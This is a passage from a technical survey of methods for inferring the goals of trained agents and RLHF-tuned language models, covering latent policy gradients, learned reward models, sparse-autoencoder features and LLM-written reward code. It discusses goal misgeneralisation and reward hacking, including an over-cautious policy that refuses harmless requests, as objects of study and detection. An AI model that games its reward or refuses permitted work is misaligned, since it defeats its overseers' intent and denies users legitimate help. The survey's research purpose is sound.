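Of the 298 agents, 108 were trained without distractors (worthless second objects in the maze). The paper reports 190 unique training pipelines, which appears to be the number of agents trained with distractors, since 298 minus 108 is 190.

The tests added a new colour and two new shapes, which gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Brown and Young ran each agent 100 times on each pair and recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither. The 89.73% accuracy mentioned earlier for their single scores per object comes from these runs and excludes pairs where the agent reached each object first about equally often.

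That result supports the logistic rule, but it isn't evidence for weighted features, because each object's score could take any value. The four-object policy would do perfectly on the same test.

The scores also show that an agent's preferences depend on its training history. Features of the first goal kept much of their value after training on a second goal that lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the second goal's new feature gained much less than it otherwise would have. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. These effects are the reason to be wary of starting one candidate's training run from another candidate's policy.

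### Simulating training with ten numbers

Brown and Young predict such preferences with a method called latent policy gradients. Instead of training a 4.8-million-parameter network, the method updates a vector z of ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. A 10×10 table S, the saliency matrix, converts z into feature weights, w = Sz. For a given training history, the method works as follows.

1. Set all ten numbers to the same starting value.
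2. Compute the value of the goal object, $v = \phi \cdot Sz$, where φ marks its colour and its shape.
3. Convert this value into the probability of reaching the goal, p = σ(v), treating "reach nothing" as an alternative with value zero.
4. Change z slightly in the direction that most increases $p + \tau h(p)$. Here h(p) is the entropy of the outcome, which is largest at p = 0.5, and τ sets how much it counts.
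5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 100 updates. If there is a second training stage, continue from the current z with the new goal.
6. For any two test objects, predict the chances of reaching one, the other or neither in proportion to the exponentials of their values, with zero as the value of neither.

If the maze has a distractor, its value enters the probability in step 3 as well. Without one, the direction in step 4 is

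$$\nabla_z J = (1 - \tau v)\,\sigma(v)\,(1 - \sigma(v))\,S^{\top}\phi$$

The updates shrink toward zero as v approaches 1/τ. Brown and Young fitted τ as 0.698, so the goal's value levels off at about 1.43, which corresponds to an 81% chance of reaching the goal when it is alone in the maze.

The saliency matrix $S$ controls how training on one object affects the value of others. Each update changes the feature weights by a multiple of $SS^{\top}\phi$. The diagonal entries of $SS^{\top}$ measure how quickly each feature gains value from its own training: 8.88 for crosses, 6.14 for rings, 4.52 for red and 1.59 for black, which is also the colour of the maze walls. The off-diagonal entries measure what Brown and Young call feature confusion, where training on one feature raises or lowers the value of another.

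Their published matrix predicts that an agent trained only on red crosses, with z starting at zero and training run to its end point, will value the red cross at 1.43, the blue cross at 0.90, the red ring at 0.35 and the blue ring at −0.18. Red's advantage over blue is 0.53 for both crosses and rings. Because the model is linear in the features, no saliency matrix or training history could make it predict the four-object policy.

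The matrix, τ and the starting value, 57 numbers in total, have to be estimated from real agents. Brown and Young simulated every agent's training, compared the predictions with the agent's actual choices, and adjusted the numbers by gradient descent to reduce the difference. All 298 agents share the same values. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages much better than a uniform guess.

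An analyst could use the fitted model in place of the simulator in the inference loop. Fitting it would require a batch of real training runs, but testing another candidate would then take 100 small updates instead of 3 million steps. Brown and Young don't do this. They predict preferences from a known training history, whereas goal inference starts from the preferences. Their training goals are also single objects, so a candidate that gave partial reward for several objects would need a different objective in step 4. Training real agents on the best-scoring candidates would be a sensible check before trusting the result.

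### What linearity costs

Brown and Young measure error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between observed and predicted outcomes, which is zero when the two agree exactly. The figures below are averages over all agents and test pairs.

| Prediction | Loss |
|---|---|
| Equal chances for all three outcomes | 0.3679 |
| Latent policy gradients, linear, no feature confusion | 0.1765 |
| Latent policy gradients, with products of features, no feature confusion | 0.1605 |
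| Latent policy gradients, linear, with feature confusion | 0.1513 |
| Best feature weights for each agent, fitted to its choices | 0.1247 |
| Best score for each object and agent, fitted to its choices | 0.0921 |

The last two rows are lower bounds, which use each agent's observed choices directly instead of predicting them from its training. The lowest loss any method can reach by giving each object a single value is 0.0921. Requiring those values to be sums of feature weights raises this minimum to 0.1247. The difference of 0.0326 comes from assuming linearity, so finding better weights would not reduce it. Overfitting probably explains little of the difference, since each agent's scores come from 27,600 test episodes.

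Feature weights achieve 88% of the improvement over equal chances that separate object scores achieve, and they use 10 numbers per agent instead of 24. So for these agents a weighted sum is a good first approximation. But the 88% is an average, and a few agents could have preferences like the four-object policy's without lowering it much. An analyst usually has one policy to explain, and the average doesn't show how well a weighted sum fits that policy.

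Adding products of features to the linear model without feature confusion reduces the loss from 0.1765 to 0.1605, and the improvement also holds for training pipelines left out of the fit. The best linear model in the table has an even lower loss (0.1513), but it isn't a fair comparison because it includes feature confusion, which Brown and Young left out of the model with products to limit its parameters. They didn't test a model with both products and feature confusion.

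All of these agents operate in mazes and share the same architecture and training algorithm. Each object combines one colour with one shape, which suits a model that adds up feature weights, but Brown and Young acknowledge that goals in other environments may not decompose this way. They also trained each agent with a single random seed. They argue that having many similar pipelines partly makes up for this, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that the seed matters a lot.

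Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, then offered them a choice between a green line and a yellow gem. Many preferred the line and others preferred the gem, although most still navigated the maze well. In a further set of 512 agents, some preferences appeared only once. Latent policy gradients give one prediction for each training history, so they can't represent this variation between seeds. In the inference loop, that variation determines how much a mismatch should count against a candidate.

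### Choosing the features

Analysts usually start with the environment's own variables, such as the type, colour and position of each object. They should also add whatever regularly accompanied reward in training, including the direction of travel, the corner where the cheese always lay and the time since the episode began. Features can also be taken from a network's activations. No method guarantees a sufficient list. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, point out that even standard all-purpose features, bumps centred on different states, require choices about where to put the bumps and how wide to make them. Choices that favour some states over others can skew the learned reward towards the favoured states.

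Features that the designer never had in mind are harder to list, as the yellow-line agents show. A person sees yellow as one colour, but the agent receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and a yellow object appears in both the red and the green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that the agents had learned to find the line mainly through one of these two channels, depending on the seed. When they retrained agents on a black background and offered a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly between the two. An analyst with features only for "yellow" and "line" can't express a preference for brightness in the green channel.

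The remedy is to compute some features from the agent's input instead of the designer's labels. In the original maze game, shrinking the image for the agent made lines invisible about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. An agent that seems to prefer gems may just see them more often. A visibility feature, or test levels where both objects survive the shrinking, would distinguish a preference for gems from a difference in visibility.

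Recorded frequencies can also understate a preference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that in about 20% of levels, an agent heading for one object first stepped on a second, invisible object because it was in the agent's path. They therefore counted an 80% choice rate as a full preference, whereas the logistic rule would convert it to a difference in value of only 1.39.

The analyst can check whether a product of features is needed before training anything. In the four-object example, the policy's log-odds of choosing red over blue are 2.94 when both objects are crosses and 0 when both are rings. With 100 choices per pair, the standard error of the difference is about 0.5, so the gap is almost six standard errors, and "red × cross" belongs in the space. If the log-odds are about equal, the analyst can leave the product out for now. The check requires test pairs that differ in only one feature,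 at more than one setting of the other features.

A mismatch found later can also suggest what to add. Prangle (2015), in *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation*, notes that if simulations can't match a particular, easily interpreted statistic, the mismatch may indicate how to improve the model. Separate choice frequencies for each pair are more useful for this than one overall score.

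### Features that occur together

If two features always appear together, the choices reveal only the sum of their weights. Suppose the analyst tests a policy only on red crosses against blue rings, and it picks the red cross 95% of the time. Then the weights for red and cross, $w_r$ and $w_c$, must sum to about 2.94, but 2.94 and 0, 0 and 2.94, or 1.47 and 1.47 all fit equally well. The prior alone determines how probability is divided among pairs with the same sum. A symmetric prior gives each weight a posterior mean of about 1.47, which is easy to misread as evidence that the policy gives equal weight to colour and shape.

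Kangasrääsiö and Kaski had the same problem in their study of menu users. Longer eye fixations and a poorer memory for the menu both make a search slower, so the estimates of the two were correlated. Reporting such weights jointly, or reporting their sum, is better than listing each with its own average.

A trained agent can also divide value between features that always occurred together in its training. This division is a property of the agent, distinct from the analyst's uncertainty. Under Brown and Young's fitted matrix, with z starting at zero, an agent trained only on red crosses puts about a third of the goal's value on red and two thirds on the cross, so the even split from a symmetric prior would be wrong for that agent. Offering it a choice between a blue cross and a red ring would show which feature it values more, and pairs that differ in only one feature would measure each weight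 separately.

Near-duplicate features cause the same ridge, and no test will remove it if the duplicates never differ in value. With independent priors of equal width, entering "red" twice also doubles the prior variance of red's total weight, which unintentionally makes a strong preference for red more plausible. The analyst should drop one of the copies. Likewise, if every object is either red or blue, only the difference between the two colour weights affects choices between objects, so the analyst can fix one weight at zero and search one fewer dimension.

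## Using a learned reward model as the candidate

A candidate reward built from hand-picked features fails when the analyst doesn't think to include the feature that matters. The analyst can instead use a learned reward model as the candidate, which is a neural network that takes a situation or a piece of text and outputs a reward. The network learns which features to use during training.

Most work of this kind studies language models tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, engineers train a reward model on people's comparisons of responses, then fine-tune a baseline language model to increase that reward while limiting how far it moves from the baseline. The analyst compares responses from the tuned and baseline models and looks for a reward that explains the difference.

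### A linear head on frozen embeddings

The least flexible option uses the internal activations of a fixed language model as features. If h(o) is the vector of activations for an output o, called its embedding, the reward is

$$R(o) = w \cdot h(o) + b$$

The analyst infers the weights w. This is the weighted sum of the previous section, except that nobody chose or named the features.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried this on two small language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They tuned each model to avoid toxic text, using rewards from a toxicity classifier. They then paired the tuned model's outputs with the baseline's and trained a linear head to score the tuned model's output higher. The recovered rewards separated toxic from non-toxic test sentences with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger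 one.

That accuracy measures how well a reward detects toxicity, not how well it matches the tuned model's goal. The recovered rewards slightly outperformed the classifier that had supplied the true reward, so they can't be exact copies of it. The choice of pairs also favours the expected answer. Joselowitz and colleagues describe taking non-toxic outputs from the tuned model and toxic ones from the baseline. Even if the tuned model had learned to give short answers instead, pairs selected this way would still train the head to detect toxicity.

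They also tuned new models on the recovered rewards. The smaller model's probability of toxic output fell from 12.38% to 6.15% with the recovered reward and to 6.71% with the original. The larger model's results are less informative because even the original reward lowered its probability only from 23.65% to 22.16%.

A linear head has an implicit prior. Text prediction shaped the embeddings, so distinctions that matter for predicting text are easy to express. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) add an explicit Gaussian prior on the weights and acknowledge that linear rewards are restrictive for complex behaviours. A linear head can't express goals that depend on a combination of properties unless the embedding already represents the combination. Some simple goals may also be hard to express. For example, an embedding that averages over the words of a response carries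 little direct information about length.

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, add a second linear head and train it only on pairs that the reward ranks wrongly or nearly ties. The total reward is

$$R(o) = (\theta_D + \theta_F)\cdot h(o) + b_D + b_F$$

where D marks the original head and F the one for failures. This is still a single linear function of the same embedding, so the second head can change which weights the search finds but doesn't add any goals to the space.

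Patel and colleagues also prove that requiring a minimum margin on the failed pairs shrinks the set of rewards that satisfy the data. But multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change the goal. If the failed pairs were already in the data and nothing limits the scale, any reward that ranks them correctly can meet the margin once it is scaled up enough. The smaller set then contains the same goals, except those that tie on a failed pair.

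### A head on sparse features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. People can often describe an entry, or feature, by looking at the texts that activate it most. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) places a frozen encoder of this kind at an intermediate layer of a language model and uses preference data to train a linear head on its features. Each reward is then a sum of contributions from features that a person can inspect. *SAFER* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to find safety-related features in a finished reward model.

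The analyst now infers one weight for each dictionary entry. The implied prior is that only a few features affect the reward of any one response. The space can be richer than a linear head on the raw embedding, because the encoder sets negative activations to zero. No weighted sum of "red" and "cross" expresses the four-object policy's goal, but one encoder feature could:

$$\max(0,\ \text{red} + \text{cross} - 1)$$

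This equals 1 for the red cross and 0 for the other three objects.

The dictionary may not contain that feature. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct embeddings, and separate entries for "red" and "cross" already reconstruct these ones perfectly, so its training doesn't favour an entry for the combination. Goals that depend on a rare property have the same problem, since an entry that is seldom active does little to reduce the average reconstruction error. The reward also can't use any information that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

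### Training the whole network

The most flexible option is to train the reward network itself, so that it can learn new features. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, do this with a method that contrasts the tuned policy $\pi_E$ with the baseline $\pi_0$. They assume that tuning made each response τ to a prompt x more or less likely according to its reward. With the strength of the drift penalty absorbed into R, this means

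$$\pi_E(\tau \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau \mid x)\,\exp R(x,\tau)}{Z(x)}$$

The partition function Z(x) is hopeless to compute, because there are too many possible responses. To avoid it, Beigi and colleagues turn the problem into a guessing game:

1. Sample one response from the tuned policy and K from the baseline, all to the same prompt.
2. Score each of them with the reward network.
3. Convert the scores into probabilities that each response is the one from the tuned policy.
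4. Adjust the network to raise the probability of the correct response.

By Bayes' rule, the probability that response i came from the tuned policy is proportional to $\pi_E(\tau_i \mid x)/\pi_0(\tau_i \mid x)$. Under the assumption above, this ratio equals $\exp R(x,\tau_i)$ divided by Z(x), which is the same for every response to the prompt and so cancels:

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp R(x,\tau_i)}{\sum_{j=0}^{K}\exp R(x,\tau_j)}$$

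Beigi and colleagues tested the method with Llama-2-7B as the baseline. They tuned it separately with each of five known reward models and used K = 4, about 50,000 contrastive pairs and a reward network of 98 million parameters. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. They claim in their introduction that it was at least 0.89 in every case, but their results contradict this. The two rewards agreed on 83.8% to 87.8% of pairwise comparisons.

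They then trained a new policy on each reconstructed reward, with the same settings as the original tuning. When GPT-4 compared the new policy's responses with the original's, it preferred the new ones 45.8% to 49.2% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference. This is one pass through the inference loop with the reconstructed reward as the only candidate, and the candidate did well. But in a separate comparison, a method that imitates the tuned policy's preferences without building a separate reward did slightly better, at 49.6% against 48.1%. Matching the original policy's responses is therefore weak evidence that a reward describes that policy's goal.

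All of these comparisons treat the training reward as the correct answer, which is reasonable if tuning instilled the intended goal. If the policy's goal misgeneralised, an inferred reward that closely matches the training reward would be wrong. For example, "coin" would be the wrong answer for the CoinRun agent that was rewarded for reaching the coin but learned to run to the end of the level.

### Finding features that indicate reward hacking

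Beigi and colleagues use the reconstructed reward to look for reward hacking, where a policy raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. A sparse autoencoder on the reward network's last hidden layer splits the reward into feature contributions:

$$\hat R(x,\tau) = \sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,\tau) + c$$

Here $f_i$ is the activation of feature i, and $\omega_i$ is its fixed effect on the reward. The autoencoder's training puts extra weight on errors that would change the reward. Unlike a sparse head used as the candidate, the autoencoder is trained after the reward has been learned, so the network may already compute combinations such as "red and a cross".

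To find the hacking features, the method needs roughly 100 to 500 responses already labelled as hacked. It counts a feature as hacking if the feature raises the reward on these responses and its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above its usual contribution. In a policy biased towards long answers, this picked out 22 features, which fell into four groups: elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. In an over-cautious policy, it picked out 19 features, for refusals, hedging and safety phrases.

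The summed contribution of the flagged features can also be used to detect hacked responses. Beigi and colleagues measured how often it ranks a hacked response above a normal one (the area under the ROC curve). They tested it on length bias, over-caution and a synthetic case in which the policy over-optimises an imperfect reward.

| Type of hacking | Reward used in training | Simple heuristic | Flagged features |
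|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic over-optimisation | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Long answers | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Over-caution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Further training that penalised the flagged features cut the over-cautious policy's refusal rate on harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while its refusal rate on harmful requests rose slightly.

These results show that the features capture kinds of hacking the researchers already knew about. Beigi and colleagues did not test any objective known to lie outside the features, and they acknowledge that the need for labelled examples limits the method's use against unanticipated hacking. This limit is easy to overlook because every unflagged feature goes into what they call the "clean" reward, which would also include any hack without labelled examples.

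### A goal can be in the space and still out of reach

A large network can represent far more goals than a linear head, but training may never find the right one. Suppose the embedding of an object in the four-object example has three coordinates: red, cross, and one hundredth of red × cross. A weighted sum of these coordinates can represent the policy's goal, since a weight of 294 on the third gives the red cross its extra value of 2.94. Suppose we also put a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on each weight, and observe 100 choices for each of the six pairs.

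The most probable weights are about 1.1 for red and 1.1 for cross, and the third coordinate adds only about 0.005 to the value of the red cross. This candidate predicts that the policy will pick the red ring over the blue ring 75% of the time, but the true figure is 50%. Bringing the third coordinate's contribution halfway to 2.94 would take nearly 80,000 choices per pair. Rescaling the coordinates fixes this only if the faint distinction has its own coordinate. Leaving out the prior doesn't fully fix it either, because gradient descent from small weights is slow to reach a large weight on a faint coordinate.

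The training data impose another limit. When Beigi and colleagues increased the reward network from 24 million to 98 million parameters, the rank correlation with the true reward rose from 0.78 to 0.89. Neither increasing it to 210 million nor doubling the data from 50,000 to 100,000 pairs made any further difference. They suggest that the limit is the amount of information in the contrast between the two policies. A larger network won't distinguish two goals that call for the same responses to every prompt in the data.

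Flexibility also causes the opposite problem, a good fit with no predictive value. In the contrastive method, the reward that fits best is

$$R(x,\tau) = \log\frac{\pi_E(\tau \mid x)}{\pi_0(\tau \mid x)} + \log Z(x)$$

A learned reward model is a restatement of how the tuned policy differs from the baseline, much like a reward for doing whatever the policy already does. It can match any pattern of behaviour on the observed prompts, and its predictions for new prompts depend entirely on how the network generalises.

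Suppose the analyst tests the four-object policy on every pair except the red cross and the red ring, and compares it with a baseline that chooses at random. When the policy can choose between the red cross and the blue ring, the best-fitting rewards are ln(0.95/0.5) ≈ 0.64 for the cross and ln(0.05/0.5) ≈ −2.30 for the ring. Their difference is again 2.94. If the network treats each pair as a separate prompt with its own rewards, it can fit all five tested pairs perfectly, but that fit doesn't constrain the sixth. With a prior centred on zero, it predicts 50% for the missing pair. A network that must give each object the same value in every pair would correctly predict 95%. The restriction helps here because the policy does have one value per object.

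### Replacing the training runs

Beigi and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning takes 20 to 50 GPU-hours, so running the inference loop on 1,000 candidates would take 20,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours. A thousand samples would also cover very little of the weight space of a network with 98 million weights. Studies of learned rewards therefore replace the training runs with methods that need less compute.

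A preference likelihood is the usual choice. It gives the probability that one output beats another as

$$P(o^+ \succ o^-) = \sigma\big(R(o^+) - R(o^-)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function. The contrastive formula reduces to this when K = 1. The computation takes a fraction of a second, but it assumes that a policy's choices follow directly from its reward, so it can't predict misgeneralisation like the CoinRun agent's. It also ignores the variation between training runs.

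An ensemble (a collection of separately fitted reward models) gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. Joselowitz and colleagues saved 60 reward models, one from each pass through the data in a single run, and suggest combining them. Eight performed similarly well (F1 scores above 0.80) but assigned quite different rewards. Some gave large negative rewards to toxic sentences, while others gave large positive rewards to non-toxic ones. Joselowitz and colleagues interpret these differences as a range of possible human preferences.

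However, some of that variety doesn't reflect different goals. Adding the same constant to every reward turns a model that mostly rewards non-toxic text into one that mostly punishes toxic text, without changing which response scores higher. The models also share embeddings and come from one run, so they can all miss the same goal, and their agreement would then look like certainty. Training agents on several of the models would at least show which differences affect behaviour.

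### Supervised reward inference

The remaining substitute is to collect many examples of behaviour with known rewards and train a network to map one to the other. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, do this for simulated robot arms. One part of their network compresses a set of trajectories T into a description of the task, and the other uses that description to predict the reward in any state s. Training minimises the squared error between predicted and true rewards. Given enough data, a flexible enough network and perfect optimisation, they prove that the prediction approaches the posterior mean:

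$$\hat R(s) = \mathbb{E}[R(s) \mid T]$$

This resembles neural posterior estimation, but it returns an average reward instead of a distribution. Schwarzer and colleagues use the average because expected return is linear in the reward, so a policy that is optimal for the average reward also has the highest expected return given uncertainty about the reward. That suits a robot that has to act, but it may mislead an analyst who wants to know a policy's goal, because the average of two plausible rewards can be implausible.

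When the true reward is missing from the training set, the ideal network still returns an average of the rewards it was trained on, weighted by how well each explains the behaviour. For example, if the training set contains only agents that like red and agents that like crosses, in equal numbers, and the record of the four-object policy favours neither explanation, the network would return an equal average of the two rewards.

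| Object | "Red is good" | "Crosses are good" | Average returned | Policy's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2.94 | 2.94 | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Red ring | 2.94 | 0 | 1.47 | 0 |
| Blue cross | 0 | 2.94 | 1.47 | 0 |
| Blue ring | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent with the average reward would pick the red ring over the blue ring 81% of the time under the logistic rule, but the policy does so only half the time. No mixture of the two training rewards can give the red cross a high value while giving both the red ring and the blue cross a value of zero. The proof also covers only behaviour that could have come from the training distribution. The network still returns a reward for other behaviour, but without any guarantee.

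In the robot experiments, the inferred reward depended heavily on the training set. In one experiment, the arm reached towards a goal position without picking anything up. The network inferred a reward for picking up an object and placing it there, and agents trained on that reward closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for agents trained on the true reward. The inference worked because the training examples paired such reaching gestures with pick-and-place rewards. From the movement alone, "reach that position" would be at least as natural a guess. The goals in these tasks were random positions, so a new task tested the network on a new position rather than a new kind of goal.

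Schwarzer and colleagues mostly used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with rewards. Their demonstrations came from scripted movements, which take little compute to generate. To apply the method to trained policies, the analyst would need to train an agent for each task. Training 1,280 agents would take about 36 GPU-days at the 40 GPU-minutes per run that Ramanauskas and Şimşek reported for their simplified maze.

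Labels also have to cover states beyond those the observed policy visits. When the labelled states missed regions that a new agent later explored, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks there, and the agent exploited them. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest collecting more labels in the states such agents reach.

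## Writing candidates in natural language or code

Some goals that are hard to express as weights are easy to put into words. "The red cross is good" describes the four-object policy's goal, which no weighted sum of "red" and "cross" can do, and "pick the colour you didn't pick last time" describes a goal that depends on history. But an agent can't train on a sentence, so a language model usually has to turn it into a reward first, and this can change the meaning.

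### From a sentence to an agent

The language model can read what an agent did and score how well it fits the sentence, or it can write reward code that then runs without it. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes the second approach with two formulas:

$$\text{code}^g \sim \text{LLM}(g, \text{info}), \qquad r^g(s) = \text{code}^g(s)$$

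Here g is the description of the goal, info is extra information about the environment, and $r^g(s)$ is the reward in state s. The symbol ∼ means that the code is a random draw, so the same sentence can produce a different reward each time. The likelihood of a sentence is therefore an average over its possible translations r:

$$p(x \mid g) = \sum_r p(x \mid r)\,p(r \mid g)$$

The factor p(x | r) is the likelihood from the original inference loop, which already averages over training runs. For a sentence such as "reach the red cross", the meaning can change at any of these steps:

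1. The analyst writes the sentence. "Reach" leaves open whether the agent has to stop at the cross or can just pass over it.
2. The language model writes the reward. It settles such questions without telling the analyst, and it may misunderstand the environment's variables.
3. Reinforcement learning trains an agent on the reward. The agent may find a way to earn it that the sentence doesn't describe.
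4. The analyst compares the agent with the observed policy. A mismatch counts against the sentence, even if the translation caused it.
5. The analyst reports the sentence. Readers interpret it in their own way, which may not match the code.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, measured how much the second step matters. They had the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward code for small grid worlds, then trained agents on it. In one world, where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal square, agents trained on the model's first attempt succeeded 58.3% of the time on average. The standard deviation was 47.3 percentage points, so most agents either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. Success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 points across different code for the same task, but only 0.3 points across repeated training runs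 on the same code. In a second experiment, which combined five reward functions with five random seeds, the code accounted for 96% of the variance, with an interval from 66% to 100%. The code mattered less in continuous-control tasks such as running.

This affects how an analyst should spend a fixed number of training runs. With F translations of a sentence and k runs on each, the variance of an average over all the runs is

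$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{code}}^2}{F} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{training}}^2}{Fk}$$

For a fixed total number of runs Fk, this is smallest when k = 1, so each new run should normally use a new translation. Repeated runs on the same code are useful only for measuring the two sources of variation separately.

Some translations into code reward behavior that defeats the purpose of the original sentence. In one case, the code gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent trained on it walked in circles and reached the goal about 5% of the time. Suppose an analyst had used that code to test whether "fetch the key, open the door and reach the goal" explains a policy that does exactly this. The new agent would have behaved nothing like the policy, so the analyst would have rejected the correct sentence.

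*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) reports that reward code written without examples often contains syntax errors and refers to variables that don't exist. Its method generates several versions and discards the invalid ones. The code that sent the agent in circles would pass this filter because that code runs without errors.

Wang and colleagues also had the language model revise the code. They trained an agent briefly, sent the model the results and a diagnosis, and repeated this up to three times. Success in the key-and-door task rose to 97.6%. However, when they gave the model the same full description of the environment and the same warnings about common mistakes for its first attempt, the benefit of revision varied between tasks and models, and none of the six comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Analysts should therefore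 start with a thorough description. They should judge any revision by whether the agent does what the sentence describes, not by whether it resembles the observed policy, because otherwise the language model can fit the code to the policy while the sentence stays the same.

### Goals as programs

An analyst can also write the candidates as code. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) represents goals that people invented as programs. Participants explored a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and described a single-player game to play there. The researchers translated 98 of these games by hand into a small programming language, where each program takes a record of play and returns a score. The language can express sequences of events, such as throwing a ball from the rug and then having it land in a bin.

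The researchers had to extend the language whenever they found a game it couldn't express. They left out six games as unclear and two as too complex, and they acknowledge that a goal like "I want to do well in school" has no obvious program. The 98 programs contained 126 distinct structures. Half of these appeared only once, and together they make up about 12% of all occurrences, so by a standard statistical rule (the Good–Turing estimate) about 12% of the structures in further games would be new. A fixed list of structures would miss these, but a grammar that combines simpler parts could build many of them.

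A follow-up by Davidson, Todd and colleagues, *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, tested whether such programs can explain behaviour. Participants invented 394 goals for a game in which they launched a ball at bins, boxes and portals, and recorded at least six attempts at each goal. A language model drafted the programs, and the researchers corrected them, checking them against the scores participants had given their own attempts.

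For 354 of these goals, the researchers computed the score of every possible shot, smoothed the scores so that near misses got some credit, and converted them into probabilities. They then took one goal's shots and asked which of N goals made them most likely. The method did substantially better than chance for every N from 2 to 8, and with N = 4 it beat the 25% chance level in all ten versions of the game. Each shot was weak evidence, since the reported fit on held-out goals implies a probability only about 2.4 times that of a uniformly random choice among the 36,000 combinations of power and angle. The correct goal was always among the options, so the experiment doesn't show what the method would do if that goal were missing.

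### Priors over sentences and programs

An unlimited set of candidates can't have an even prior, because the probabilities have to add up to one. A common choice for programs is a grammar that gives each building block a probability, so that longer programs are less likely. If each extra condition halves the prior, "the red cross is good" starts with half the probability of "red is good". Observing choices between the red ring and the blue ring quickly outweighs this difference. The policy picks each ring half the time, while "red is good" predicts that it picks the red one 95% of the time, so each observed choice multiplies the odds in favour of "the red cross is good" by about 2.3 on average. The prior matters much more for sentences that the tests can't distinguish.

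For a candidate written in natural language, the analyst can use the probability that a language model assigns to the sentence as a prior. That probability depends on how common the wording is as well as how plausible the goal is. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) had a similar problem in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* with a prior based on word frequencies. They matched people's guesses better after flattening the frequencies, so that a word 10,000 times as common as another became only about 10 times as likely.

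Davidson and colleagues learned a score for how human-like a goal is. It combines 89 features of a program, with weights chosen to separate the 98 real games from corrupted versions. They suggest that goal programs could provide a prior for inferring people's goals, but the follow-up used no such prior. Such a prior would suit trained policies less well, because a person would be unlikely to invent a goal based on a single colour channel, as the yellow-line agents' goal seemed to be.

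### Proposing candidates during inference

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues studied how an observer can infer a goal without listing every possibility. In their task, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell an English word, and the observer guesses the word as the stack grows. They tested 100 people on 16 scenarios, with 50 people per scenario. The blocks in each scenario could spell between 145 and 807 words.

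Their algorithm keeps a small set of N guesses. After each move, it does the following:

1. Propose N new words by completing a partial word on the table, using letter statistics.
2. Give each new word g a weight based on the behaviour x so far, $w = p(g)\,p(x \mid g)/Q(g \mid x)$, where Q is the probability of proposing it.
3. Update the weights of the earlier guesses according to how well they explain the latest move.
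4. Draw N guesses in proportion to their weights, and merge identical ones.

For example, when the agent puts "i" on top of "nk", the algorithm may propose "pink". If the agent then puts "t" on top of the "p" block, "pink" becomes much less likely, because the agent would have to undo that move.

Dividing by the proposal probability Q prevents a candidate from gaining weight just because the language model proposes it often. Suppose the model makes 100 proposals for the four-object policy: "red is good" 60 times, "crosses are good" 35 times and "the red cross is good" 5 times. If these counts match its proposal probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, dividing each count by its probability gives every sentence a total of 100 before the prior and the likelihood are applied.

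The probability Q can be hard to compute if the language model reasons before it writes, because many lines of reasoning could lead to the same sentence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had the same kind of problem with partial words, which their proposer picks at random. They divide by the word's probability given the partial word that was picked, which gives the right weight on average.

The table shows the average probability that each method gave to the true word. The fast and thorough planners are two ways of predicting how an agent would build a given word.

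| Method | Probability of the true word | Seconds per move |
|---|---|---|
| Every word, fast planner | 0.153 | 7.31 |
| Every word, thorough planner | 0.186 | 37.95 |
| Proposals with weights, N = 2, fast planner | 0.177 | 0.08 |
| Proposals with weights, N = 20, thorough planner | 0.204 | 2.14 |
| Proposals without weights, N = 20 | 0.147 | 0.001 |

Considering every word was not the most accurate method. It computes the posterior exactly, but the prior and the planner are approximations, so the result can still be inaccurate. Proposals with weights were fast but less consistent. With N = 2 and the fast planner, the probability of the true word had a standard deviation of 0.218 across runs, compared with 0.069 for N = 20.

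Neither this method nor Davidson and colleagues' trains an agent on each candidate. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the full loop. A language model reads expert demonstrations, writes reward functions in Python and revises them using the states they score incorrectly. The method can also train an agent on the best reward so far and use that agent's behaviour as new counterexamples. It returns the single best reward instead of a posterior.

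In 20 grid-world tasks, the inferred rewards always scored held-out expert states above states from an untrained agent. But a wrong reward can easily pass this test, since an untrained agent rarely does anything useful. Training agents on the rewards revealed a difference that the test missed. In a task about opening a matching door, agents trained on the inferred reward succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true reward.

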